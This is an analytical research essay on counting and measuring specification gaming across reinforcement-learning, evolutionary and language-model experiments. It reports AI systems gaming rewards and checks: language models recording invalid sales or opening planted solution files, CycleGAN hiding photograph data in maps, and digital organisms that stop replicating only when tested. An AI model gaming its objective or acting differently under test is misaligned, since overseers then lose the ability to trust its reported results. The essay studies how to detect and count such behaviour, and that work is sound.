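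In Bank Heist, the agent discovered that bonuses reappear when the player changes level. It collected the same bonus until time ran out and ended with a poor score. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The agents found these loops quickly and stayed in them for the rest of training. The problem may have been weak search, because an agent that explored more might have found larger rewards elsewhere.

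Later scores in Bank Heist fit this explanation. *GDI* (2021), a paper on a newer training method, reports that Rainbow scored 1,358 after 200 million frames of play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists scores for three agents that trained for much longer. R2D2 scored about 46,300 after 10 billion frames, NGU 17,400 after 35 billion, and Agent57 about 23,100 after 100 billion.

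In Kangaroo, R2D2 scored slightly less than Rainbow despite 50 times as much training, while NGU and Agent57 scored between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the later agents left the loops or just went round them faster. The algorithms also differed in more than training length.

The games also varied somewhat. Toromanoff and colleagues note that some researchers stop a game after 5 minutes and others after 30, so an agent that scores points in an endless loop could score six times as much under the longer limit. Some also make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random, which hurts agents that rely on an exact sequence of moves.

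The emulator, which runs the old games on modern computers, has bugs of its own. When agents reached a million points in Asterix, it gave them a reward of minus one million, sending their score back to zero. By chance, Toromanoff and colleagues found another bug, which made some games impossible to finish.

### Exploits that appeared late in hide-and-seek

Another way to increase search in a fixed simulator is to train the same agents for longer. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers when they could see a hider.

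| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
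| Later | Hiders lock the boxes before building a shelter |

The clearest exploit is riding a box, which the researchers call box surfing. The simulator lets agents push themselves along whether or not they are touching the ground, so when a seeker stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected moving the ramps away to be the last stage, and Quanta Magazine reported that they had not foreseen box surfing. They would probably not have discovered it if they had stopped training after 300 million games.

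The late appearance of box surfing seems to support the claim that stronger search finds less obvious exploits, but it may partly reflect what the hiders were learning. Seekers had little use for box surfing while they could still carry a ramp to the shelter, and it became valuable only after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

The 270 million games between ramp locking and box surfing are a better guide to how hard the exploit was to find, although the hiders kept learning during that period. A cleaner test would be to freeze the hiders' policy once they lock the ramps and train new seekers with networks of various sizes against that fixed policy.

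Baker and colleagues also varied the batch size, the amount of experience the agents learn from in each update. Agents with a batch size of 32,000 or more learned to lock the ramps. According to OpenAI's post about the experiment, agents with a batch size of 8,000 or 16,000 never did so in the allotted number of games. But locking the ramps is a legitimate strategy, and the researchers don't report the same comparison for box surfing.

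Simplifying the arena can also remove an exploit from the results without any change in the search. With the batch size held constant, agents trained in fully randomised arenas went through all six stages. When the researchers removed the walls, agents reached only four, so box surfing never appeared. With one player on each team and no walls, they reached only two.

The arena's rules already blocked at least one exploit. Agents lose points for going too far outside the play area, and Pan and colleagues note that without this penalty the hiders learn to run away endlessly. Baker and colleagues mention that agents exploited other inaccuracies in the physics, but don't say when this first happened.

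### Why a good optimizer may find only one exploit

An experiment with an ice hockey video game shows why the number of different exploits a search finds can be a misleading measure of its strength. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, used reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of EA Sports NHL 26. The agent played a forward, with controls and reaction times like those of a human player.

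The researchers first trained 20 agents separately, each from a different random starting point. All 20 ended up scoring in one of two ways. Nine took a quick shot from the left side of the goal, and 11 took a backhand shot from the right.

They then trained ten agents one after another. Once an agent had settled on a way of scoring, later agents got no reward for using the same type of shot within two metres of the same position. The ten agents found ten different ways to score.

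Six of the strategies resembled exploits that human testers had already found in hours of play but that the developers had not yet fixed in the old version of the game the researchers used. The agents also found ways to score without shooting. The researchers' software missed these at first because it checked only for shots. People still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were fair ways to score.

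Both tests used the same learning algorithm, so the fivefold increase in strategies came from the rule that forced the agents to differ. The total also depended on when the researchers stopped. In a longer series of 30 agents, 19 met the minimum success rate of 10 percent, but only 3 of the last 11 did. This series and a second one each produced some strategies that the other did not.

Strong optimizers tend to settle on the highest-scoring behaviour, so they may find the same exploit every time, while weaker ones can get stuck at different local optima. Suppose an environment has five exploits, and let p_i be the chance that a run ends in exploit i. After n runs, the expected number of different exploits found is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all five.

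If an environment has five exploits and a weak search ends in each one 20 percent of the time, 10 runs will find about 4.5 different exploits on average. A stronger search might end in the most profitable exploit 96 percent of the time and in each of the others 1 percent of the time. Ten runs of that search will find only about 1.4 different exploits, although every run ends in one. If the intended behaviour scored best, a strong search might find no exploits.

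Repairs can also increase the number of exploits found. Developers who fix one exploit and retrain the agent may discover the one with the next-highest reward, and after several repairs they will have a list of exploits even though the search never grew stronger. For these reasons, the number of different exploits is a poor measure of optimization power. More useful measures are how much proxy reward agents gain from an exploit, or how often they use one that researchers already know about.

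### Reasoning training and reasoning effort in language models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave a fixed set of tasks to four pairs of language models and found that reasoning training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. In the pair with the smallest increase, the earlier model had already learned from examples written by other reasoning models. The next smallest increase was 56 percent.

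Gaming rose by an average of 301 percent on coding tasks but by only 43 percent on the rest. The developers' reasoning training had included many coding problems, so the models may have learned to game coding tests during training. The increase may therefore reflect a learned habit as well as a greater ability to find exploits. The researchers could not examine the training to check this.

Raising the reasoning effort comes closer to changing the search alone, because the same model works on a problem for longer before it answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared 2,480 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning with 16,000 for some models, and the developer's low and high settings for others. All six models gamed more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

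The effect also varied by task, and for every model, more reasoning reduced gaming on at least one task. In one task, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. With more reasoning, the two Claude models did this less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it more often. Across all the tasks, the Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

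Extra reasoning may help a language model find an exploit, but it may also help the model infer that the user would not want it. A classical agent learns only from its reward and has no separate instruction from which to infer this. The weak effect of reasoning effort on language models is therefore not good evidence that stronger search had a weak effect on classical agents.

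## How many exploits go unrecorded, and can they be counted?

Pan and colleagues found that larger networks did harm with five of their nine proxies, a rate they could report because they also counted the other four. We can't calculate a similar rate from the historical record because nobody counted the experiments without gaming. Researchers can recover some of the missing numbers by comparing independent lists of exploits, running automatic detectors on every training run, planting known flaws and logging each use, or inspecting reward functions without training an agent.

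### Overlap between lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works with lists. If two people independently collect n₁ and n₂ exploits, and m exploits appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the lists have 30 and 20 cases and share 10, so half of the second list is also in the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the first list must contain about half of them, so the total is about 60. Together the lists contain 40 different cases, which leaves about 20 that neither collector found.

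The estimate is reliable only if every case has roughly the same chance of entering a list, and if being in one list does not make a case more likely to enter the other. Famous exploits break the first condition. Suppose there are 100 exploits, 20 famous and 80 obscure, and each collector has an 80 percent chance of finding a famous one and a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure one. Each list will have about 24 cases, and the lists will share about 13.6, nearly all of them famous. The formula then gives about 42 exploits, less than half the true number.

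In principle, estimating the famous and obscure cases separately would avoid this error. The famous cases give 16 × 16 / 12.8, or 20, and the obscure ones give 8 × 8 / 0.8, or 80. But two real lists of this size would have a 45 percent chance of sharing no obscure case, and the formula would then divide by zero.

Copying breaks the second condition. If the collector with 20 cases copies five more from the other list, that collector's list grows to 25 and the overlap grows to 15. The estimate falls from 60 to 50, although the number of exploits has not changed.

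Applied to the real lists, the formula can give an estimate that is far too low to believe. Krakovna's spreadsheet has 62 entries and shares about 15 with the Lehman collection, which has at least two gaming cases that the spreadsheet lacks. If those two are the only ones, the formula gives 62 × 17 / 15, or about 70 exploits in total. The two sources contain 64 between them, so only about six exploits would be missing from both. But Krakovna took 14 of the shared cases from the Lehman collection, so the overlap mostly reflects copying.

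The estimate comes out too high when collectors search in different places, because their lists overlap less. A list of evolutionary cases and a list of reinforcement-learning cases would share very few exploits. A sequel that left out the original's cases would share none with it, however few exploits existed. Fame and copying, which increase overlap, probably affect the existing lists more, so an estimate from them would come out too low.

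Even two independent lists could only help to count exploits that had some chance of being listed, which excludes those that nobody noticed. In the product model, the overlap between lists can help to estimate P(collected), and perhaps P(reported), but not P(noticed). It also provides no information about experiments without gaming.

The method might work better on training runs, which researchers can make independent. In the NHL 26 study, two series of agents each found some strategies that the other missed, and researchers could apply the formula to the overlap between such series. But easy exploits would cause the same problem as famous ones, because most series would find them.

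### Detectors on every episode

For classical reinforcement learning, a July 2025 study by Shihab and two colleagues comes closest to supplying a denominator, because its count of 15,247 training episodes includes those without gaming. The study used five learning algorithms and 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid navigation tasks, and three environments built to provoke gaming.

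To label an episode as gaming, the researchers needed a true objective for each environment. Five experts agreed on these over three rounds of discussion, choosing measures such as game completion in Atari and energy efficiency for the simulated robots. A robot that ran fast but wasted energy might therefore count as gaming, although many researchers would call it a success.

Three experts then labelled 2,156 episodes by hand and judged that 21.3 percent involved gaming. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the other 13,091 episodes, the researchers used six automatic detectors and counted an episode as gaming if at least three flagged it. One detector compares the proxy reward with true performance, another checks whether the correlation between them weakens, and others flag unusual sequences of actions, or scores far outside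 the normal range.

The precision of 78.4 percent and recall of 81.7 percent come only from the hand-labelled episodes. The researchers acknowledge that testing the detectors against labels the detectors produced would be circular. The overall rate also depends on how many detectors must agree. Among the episodes without expert labels, 18.3 percent had flags from only one or two detectors, and the researchers found that these often involved subtle or emerging gaming. Counting them would raise the rate for the whole dataset from 23.7 percent to about 39 percent.

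Some of the detectors use early training as their baseline for normal behavior. If an agent finds an exploit almost immediately, as Feldt's program did with the overflow in the aircraft simulation, the exploit would become part of that baseline and the detectors could miss it.

In a separate experiment with 600 training runs, the researchers varied the reward itself. Gaming was 31.2 percent less frequent when the proxy closely matched the true objective, 18.7 percent less frequent when the agent received reward often, and 9.4 percent more frequent when the reward function was complex. (These appear to be percentage points.) The finding about a closer match is nearly true by definition. The finding about complexity is more relevant to the historical record, since it suggests that gaming could have become more common simply because researchers wrote more complicated rewards.

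Several details make the study hard to rely on. Running every algorithm in every environment ten times would take 750 runs, which leaves about 20 episodes per run. Yet the paper reports that gaming emerged between episodes 200 and 800. Both can be true only if the researchers kept a small sample of episodes from much longer runs, and the paper does not describe such a sample. The paper also calls the 2,156 labelled episodes "non-hacking" in one passage, although the experts found gaming in about a fifth of them. In another, it reports that gaming was 31.2 percent higher with discrete actions than with continuous control. But 31.2 percent was the rate in the Atari games, about 70 percent higher than the 18.4 percent rate for the simulated robots.

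The paper has also changed a great deal since then. The January 2026 revision of *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a method that makes controlled changes to separate real improvement from the exploitation of things like formatting or physics bugs. The new abstract keeps the 15 environments, five algorithms, 2,156 labelled episodes and the same precision and recall. It no longer mentions the 15,247 episodes or the effects of reward properties, and it adds tests on language models. A new detection method would be unlikely to match the old one's precision and recall to a tenth of a percentage point, so somebody should replicate these figures before others use them to correct a count.

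### Why one correction does not suit every environment

At the reported precision and recall, 100 flagged episodes correspond to about 96 true cases, because the false alarms and the missed cases almost cancel. But this estimate holds only where gaming is about as common as it was in the labelled episodes.

Let b be the base rate, the true share of episodes that involve gaming. Let r be the recall and f the share of innocent episodes that the detectors wrongly flag. Then

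precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With b at 21.3 percent, the published precision and recall imply that f is about 6.1 percent. The following table keeps r and f at those values and changes only the base rate. The corrected count is what a researcher would get by multiplying the number of flags by 0.96.

| True cases per 1,000 episodes | Flags | Precision | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 0% | 58 |
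| 20 | 76 | 21% | 73 |
| 213 | 222 | 78% | 213 |
| 500 | 439 | 93% | 421 |

The standard correction gives 58 cases even where no agent games its objective. It also understates the differences between environments. Gaming is 25 times as common in the last row as in the second, but the corrected counts differ by a factor of less than six.

A better correction subtracts the expected false alarms first. If s is the share of episodes that the detectors flag, r is their recall and f is their false-alarm rate, the base rate is (s − f) / (r − f). For 76 flags in 1,000 episodes this gives the correct rate of 2 percent. But the correction assumes that f and r are the same everywhere, and they probably aren't. Recall in the 2025 study ranged from 74.8 percent for direct tampering with the reward to 87.1 percent for the category the researchers call specification gaming. Small errors in f matter most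 where gaming is rare. If the true false-alarm rate in an environment is 8 percent instead of 6.1, the formula will give a base rate of 2.5 percent even if there is no gaming.

Comparing old and new environments would raise the same problem. For a reliable comparison, researchers would have to label a sample of episodes by hand in each environment and estimate the error rates separately.

### Planted exploits

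Researchers can avoid most detection errors by planting the exploits themselves. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* for language models playing 21 text-based games. They wrapped each game in software that handles every action and gives the model access to a simulated file system. They planted flaws and wrote an exact rule for when an action counts as using one.

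Some flaws were files containing the solution to a puzzle. Others were bugs in the game's code, which the model could read. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the planted bug let a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the game filled out any shorter guess with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

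Roth and colleagues tested 12 models in series of three games, with each model remembering the earlier games in a series. The hack rate is the share of series in which the model used a planted flaw at least once.

| Planted flaw | Average hack rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Opponent's instructions in a file | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
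| Solution in a file | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| File that alters what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The average over all four types was 17.2 percent, but that figure depends on the mix of flaws. A test with only code bugs would have given a rate about nine times as high as one with only the files that alter what the opponent sees. The mix also affects how the models rank. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a solution file but used code bugs in 40 percent of its series, while Gemini 3.1 Pro opened solution files in 7.2 percent and used code bugs in 8 percent.

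The rates for single models are uncertain because each is based on 25 series, five for each of the five games with code bugs. GPT-5.4's rate of 28 percent means about 7 of its 25 series. Even if the series were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 49 percent.

The hack rate also depends on the length of the series. If a model had a 10 percent chance of using a flaw in each game, independently, the hack rate would be 27 percent for series of three games and 65 percent for series of ten. Researchers who compare hack rates therefore need to give every agent the same number of opportunities.

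In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder while leaving the flaws in place. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most of the five models and most games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. The models stayed the same, so better search can't explain the increase.

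They also made a flaw harder to reach. At the easiest setting in Wordle, the prompt gave the location of the solution file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many others. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Two models opened it every time when given its location and never at any other setting.

In series of ten Wordle games, three models often played several games before they first opened the solution file, and once they had opened it, they almost always did so again. Two other models never opened it. A test of one game per model would have missed many of these cases.

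### Could the same design work for classical agents?

A classical version could use an ordinary physics simulator with one deliberate fault, such as a patch of floor that returns more energy than it receives. The simulator would log every contact with the patch and the reward the agent gained from it. Researchers could train networks of several sizes and record how many runs exploited the patch, and after how much training. The count would include every run, even those in which the agent never touched the patch, and would not depend on anyone noticing odd behaviour.

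They could also vary how hard the patch is to reach, which would give P(found) for each network size at each level of difficulty. If the DeepMind argument is right, larger networks should have their greatest advantage on the exploits that are hardest to reach. The historical record has no data that could test this.

Task difficulty might also have the same effect on classical agents, though perhaps for a different reason. A classical agent that cannot learn the intended behaviour gets little reward for attempting it, so a mediocre exploit may score higher. If so, gaming would have increased as researchers moved to harder tasks, even if search had not become stronger. All five language models used the flaws less often when the prompt forbade it, but this effect would not carry over to classical agents, which normally receive no such prompt.

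The rule for counting exploits would need to change. Roth and colleagues count any reading of a solution file as a hack, although the prompt did not forbid looking at other files and, as they acknowledge, a model may open one out of curiosity. A classical agent explores partly at random, so it will sometimes step on the faulty patch by accident. A better rule would count a run only if the trained policy repeatedly returns to the patch and earns more reward by doing so.

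Planted flaws could help researchers estimate how many natural ones exist. Software testers call this fault seeding, and it uses the same reasoning as capture-recapture. Suppose researchers plant 20 flaws in a simulator, and their agents find 10 of them along with 15 natural flaws. If the agents find natural flaws as easily as planted ones, they have found about half of the natural flaws, and the simulator has about 30 in total.

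But planted flaws may be easier or harder for agents to find than natural ones. A designer can plant only a flaw that somebody has thought of and can describe in a rule. The soft robots in Cheney's simulator exploited a connection between body size and time step that the designers had overlooked. If agents find half of the planted flaws but only a tenth of the natural ones, finding 15 natural flaws implies a total of 150, five times the estimate of 30. The estimate can also be too high, because some natural exploits, such as flipping the Lego block, are easier to find than any flaw a designer would bother to plant.

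Roth and colleagues also say that their method assumes a clean base environment and does not suit complex ones with existing bugs. That would exclude many of the physics simulators in the historical record. Agents in such a simulator might find a natural exploit that earns more reward than the planted one, so the log would show no gaming. Researchers would also have to measure the true reward, as Pan and colleagues did.

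### Auditing reward functions on paper

Some flaws in a reward can be found by reading its formula, whether or not an agent ever learns to exploit them. Suppose a reward for a self-driving car gives 1 point for every metre of progress and takes away 100 points for a crash. A car that drives 200 metres and crashes earns 100 points, while a parked car earns none.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight simple checks for flaws in reward functions. They applied the checks to published research on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found "near-universal flaws". According to the journal version (2023), they surveyed work from top-tier venues and closely examined the reward functions it reported.

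An audit of this kind can estimate the share of papers with flawed rewards, because the auditors choose the papers before they know which rewards are flawed. It also doesn't depend on how well agents search, since it counts flaws that no agent has found. In the product model, it helps estimate the number of latent exploits per project.

Knox and colleagues' audit of reward functions for driving does not measure how often agents exploit the flaws it found. Even with Pan and colleagues' deliberately flawed proxies, larger networks did not always earn a lower true reward. An audit of reward functions would also miss bugs in the simulator. Driving may be unusual, although Knox and colleagues suspect the same flaws are common in other fields.

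If nearly all reward functions in a field are already flawed, the share of flawed ones can't rise much. A large increase in reported gaming would then need some other cause, such as more flaws per function, more projects, better search or better reporting. Auditors could check whether flaws per function have increased by applying the same checks to reward functions from the 1990s and the late 2010s, wherever papers describe the reward in enough detail.

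Designers usually adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves acceptably, so published reward functions have already been through some selection. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, reproduced this process in a controlled study and found evidence of overfitting. An overfitted reward function works under the conditions in which its designer tested it, such as a particular learning algorithm, but may work badly under others.

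They also found that experts tend to judge how good each action is in each situation, while the algorithm maximizes the total reward over time. Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot 1 point for every step it spends beside the customer's door and 10 points for handing over the parcel, which ends the episode. Delivering sensibly scores higher than one step of waiting, but a robot that waits at the door for an entire 100-step episode can earn 100 points.

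Designing rewards by trial and error also keeps gaming out of the published record, because papers normally describe only the version of the reward that worked. The designer has removed the exploits that one algorithm found from that version, but it may still contain exploits that the algorithm could not find. Researchers who kept every discarded reward function and its training runs could count how many versions were gamed. They could also train stronger agents on the final version and count the exploits that the original algorithm missed.

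## What would make one exploit subtler than another?

An exact count of exploits would test whether stronger search finds more of them, but testing whether it finds subtler ones requires a measure of subtlety. People may call an exploit subtle because it is hard for a search to find, hard for an observer to notice, hard to explain once noticed, or close to the behaviour the designer wanted.

An exploit can be hard to find, hard to notice or hard to explain, and any one of these difficulties can occur without the others. Box surfing took about 380 million games of hide-and-seek to appear, but anyone who watches a recording can see a seeker gliding across the floor on a box. Feldt's landing software found its overflow exploit almost at once, but Feldt understood it only after tracing the problem to the simulator's force calculation.

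If "subtle" only means hard to find, the claim that stronger searches find subtler exploits is nearly true by definition, because a stronger search is one that can reach more behaviours. Designers have more reason to worry if exploits that are hard to find are also hard to notice, and only experiments can show whether they are.

### How to measure each meaning

Researchers could measure how hard an exploit is to find by training many agents in the same environment and recording how many search steps each takes before first using it. To exclude accidental uses, they could count the exploit as found only when a saved policy uses it in at least half of its test episodes. The result would apply only to that algorithm and environment, because search steps in different settings, such as a generation of circuits and a game of hide-and-seek, are not comparable units.

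Researchers could measure how hard an exploit is to notice by showing video clips to people who know the intended task but not which clips contain gaming. Some clips must show normal behaviour, because suspicious viewers will flag that too. If a share h of viewers flag the exploit and a share f flag normal clips, the share who really spotted the exploit is about (h − f) / (1 − f). If h is 70 percent and f is 20 percent, that is about 63 percent.

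For old cases, the best substitute measure of subtlety is how the designers noticed the exploit. Sometimes the score revealed it. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that a researcher named Krcah evolved to jump. Their scores suddenly rose almost tenfold, and watching them showed that they were tall poles that somersaulted without jumping. In other cases, somebody had to check something besides the score. One team evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but presented food and poison in strict alternation. The best networks ignored the food and reversed their last result. The researchers became suspicious when they saw that these networks had almost no internal connections.

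An explanation is good if it predicts what will happen when somebody changes the system. Researchers could therefore measure how hard an exploit is to explain by asking experts to predict the effects of a set of changes and counting the correct answers.

An anomaly detector can measure how close an exploit is to the intended behaviour by comparing the agent with one that people already trust.

### A test of anomaly detectors

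Pan and colleagues tried this with agents from their traffic and COVID simulations. For each task, they chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour as the trusted policy. The detectors had to separate problematic policies from acceptable ones without access to the true reward.

At regular intervals, a detector compares how likely the unknown agent and the trusted policy are to take each action in the same situation. It measures the difference with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The version of the Hellinger distance used here is ½Σ(√p − √q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they have no actions in common. If one policy tightens the COVID rules 90 percent of the time and keeps them 10 percent of the time, and the other does the reverse, the distance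 is 0.4. The detector then takes either the mean or the range of the distances from the whole run.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
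| Merging highway, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging highway, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging highway, speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector did well on every task. The two that used the mean were close to guessing on the speed proxy, where larger networks blocked the ramp. The problematic policies in the test may not all have done this, but a person watching one that did would see a car standing still while others drove past. A detector can therefore struggle to pick up an exploit that is obvious to a person watching.

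Averaging may explain the poor results. In the traffic tasks, the detectors made 27 comparisons per run. Suppose a policy differs from the trusted one by 0.9 at one crucial moment and by 0.1 at the other 26. Its mean distance is 0.13 and its range is 0.8. A harmless policy that always differs by 0.2 has a higher mean but a range of zero.

The results are also less certain than the percentages suggest. The first task had only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so ranking one pair differently would change the AUROC by almost 5 points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the first task, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies as problematic.

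Distance from a trusted policy doesn't measure harm either, because an agent that discovered a much better way to merge would also look anomalous.

### A circuit that needed disconnected parts

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip. It had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. After about 4,100 generations of 50 circuits, or roughly 200,000 tests, the last unwanted spikes disappeared from the output, and it looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

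To learn which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values, keeping each change if the circuit still worked. Some cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Holding one of these cells constant severely disrupted the circuit. He suggested that these cells might act through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

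Whether this was gaming is debatable. Thompson had deliberately left evolution free to use the physics of the chip, and Lehman and colleagues place the circuit among valid solutions. It would be a failure only if the designer wanted a circuit that also worked outside the conditions in which it evolved. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but became less steady outside it. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the fittest circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness.

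### Hidden photographs

CycleGAN is a system of neural networks that can learn to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps into photographs. Its training has two main goals. A generated map must look real to another network, and converting it back must recover the original photograph. The second goal is meant to make the map represent what is in the photograph. But an ordinary map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof, so it does not contain enough information to recover the photograph exactly.

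Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN hid details of the original photograph in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. They noticed because a reconstructed photograph showed black dots on a white roof that was plain grey in the map.

Increasing the contrast revealed texture in parts of the map that looked blank. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the maps was enough to do nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

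Chu and colleagues also found that as training continued, a smaller change to a map could make the system produce a chosen photograph. This is a rare hint that more search can make an exploit harder to see with the data and objective unchanged. But they measured changes they had designed themselves, not the pattern the system hid, and they do not report how much smaller the changes became.

### Organisms that stopped for the test

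Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations while preventing them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and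 removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

A simple model shows why occasional cheating worked. If an organism performs the useful tasks with probability q, it passes the test with probability 1 − q, and its average advantage afterwards is proportional to q. Its expected benefit is therefore proportional to q(1 − q), which is greatest when q is 0.5. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times and rejected it after any fast result, the benefit would have been proportional to q(1 − q)¹⁰, which is greatest when q is about 0.09.

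A stricter test would have favoured organisms that cheated less often and were harder to catch, even if the search had not improved. CycleGAN's training creates a similar pressure, because the network that judges the maps penalises visible traces. Pan and colleagues also warn that agents trained against an anomaly detector may find ways around it. If designers tested their agents more thoroughly over the years, that alone could have made the surviving exploits subtler, so better testing is another confound.

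### How the cases compare

In OpenAI's boat race, by contrast, the agent's score alone would look like success, but a few seconds of video show the boat going in circles.

Nobody has shown these cases to blinded observers or run a common anomaly detector on them, so the entries for those measures are estimates.

| Measure | Evolved circuit | CycleGAN | Test-sensing organisms | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
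| Search before first use | Unknown, but clean output took about 200,000 tests | Unknown, but within 500 passes through the data | Unknown, but some time after the start | Unknown |
| Observers who would spot it | Almost none | Few from the map, many from the map and both photographs | Few from the test alone | Almost all |
| How the designers noticed | Separate check of the cells | Looking at the images | Rising replication rate | Probably watching |
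| Difficulty of explaining it | High | Moderate | Low once Ofria checked the inputs | Low |
| Likely anomaly score | Very low for the output | Low for the map | High, because replication stopped | High |

The measures of subtlety conflict most for the organisms. They evaded a test built to catch them, but they stopped replicating, so a detector that compared them with their parents would have flagged them easily. Ofria's test missed this because it checked only for faster replication. He noticed the exploit through a number he was already tracking, which also makes it look unsubtle.

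CycleGAN and the boat race receive the same grade for how people noticed them, although CycleGAN's exploit is almost invisible in the map and the boat's is obvious on the screen. The circuit is the hardest to explain, but it did what its designer asked. It is almost twenty years older than the boat race and subtler on every measure where the two can be compared, but four cases chosen for their differences can't establish a trend.

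The most useful measure for the claim about stronger search would be the number of steps before the system first used the exploit, but none of the four reports gives it. To measure this, researchers would have had to save earlier versions of the system and check them for the exploit. Thompson photographed the output at many stages of evolution but does not report when the disconnected cells began to affect it.

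### Did the designers notice?

A grade of subtlety based on how somebody noticed an exploit depends on the designers' skill, attention and tools, so it can change while the exploit stays the same. Grading the whole record this way is tempting because old reports often mention how somebody noticed the exploit.

An exploit that the people running a search miss can be obvious to a specialist. Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very highly and delighted the team. According to Lehman and colleagues, an expert then said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept them, because they showed chaotic piles of rock.

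How subtle an exploit seems also depends on the tools used to detect it. Thompson used an automatic program to hold cells of his circuit constant, but some cells had effects too small for the program to detect. The damage became noticeable only after the program had held all of these cells constant. Even then, Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to look for occasional spikes. With a less sensitive test, he might have concluded that some of these cells did nothing.

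People also suspect exploits that do not exist. Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. His team expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution worked in every possible case. It saved space by relying on the order in which the software applied the rules. A record of designers' suspicions would therefore include false alarms, as well as leaving out the exploits they missed.

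Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although they still meet surprises. Suppose experts notice an exploit 70 percent of the time and beginners 20 percent. If experts make up 60 percent of a field, people will notice the exploit half the time. If newcomers reduce that share to 20 percent, people will notice it only 30 percent of the time. The exploit would seem to have become subtler, although only the observers had changed. Reinforcement learning attracted many newcomers in the late 2010s, but they also had better video and software, so exploits could have become either more or less likely to be noticed overall.

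### Surprise and hindsight

Collectors often choose cases because they are surprising, but surprising cases are not necessarily subtle. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. One team asked for the fastest gait in which none of a six-legged robot's feet touched the ground, and assumed no such gait existed. The robot turned over and walked on its elbows. This surprised the researchers, but it was a legitimate solution and easy to see in the video.

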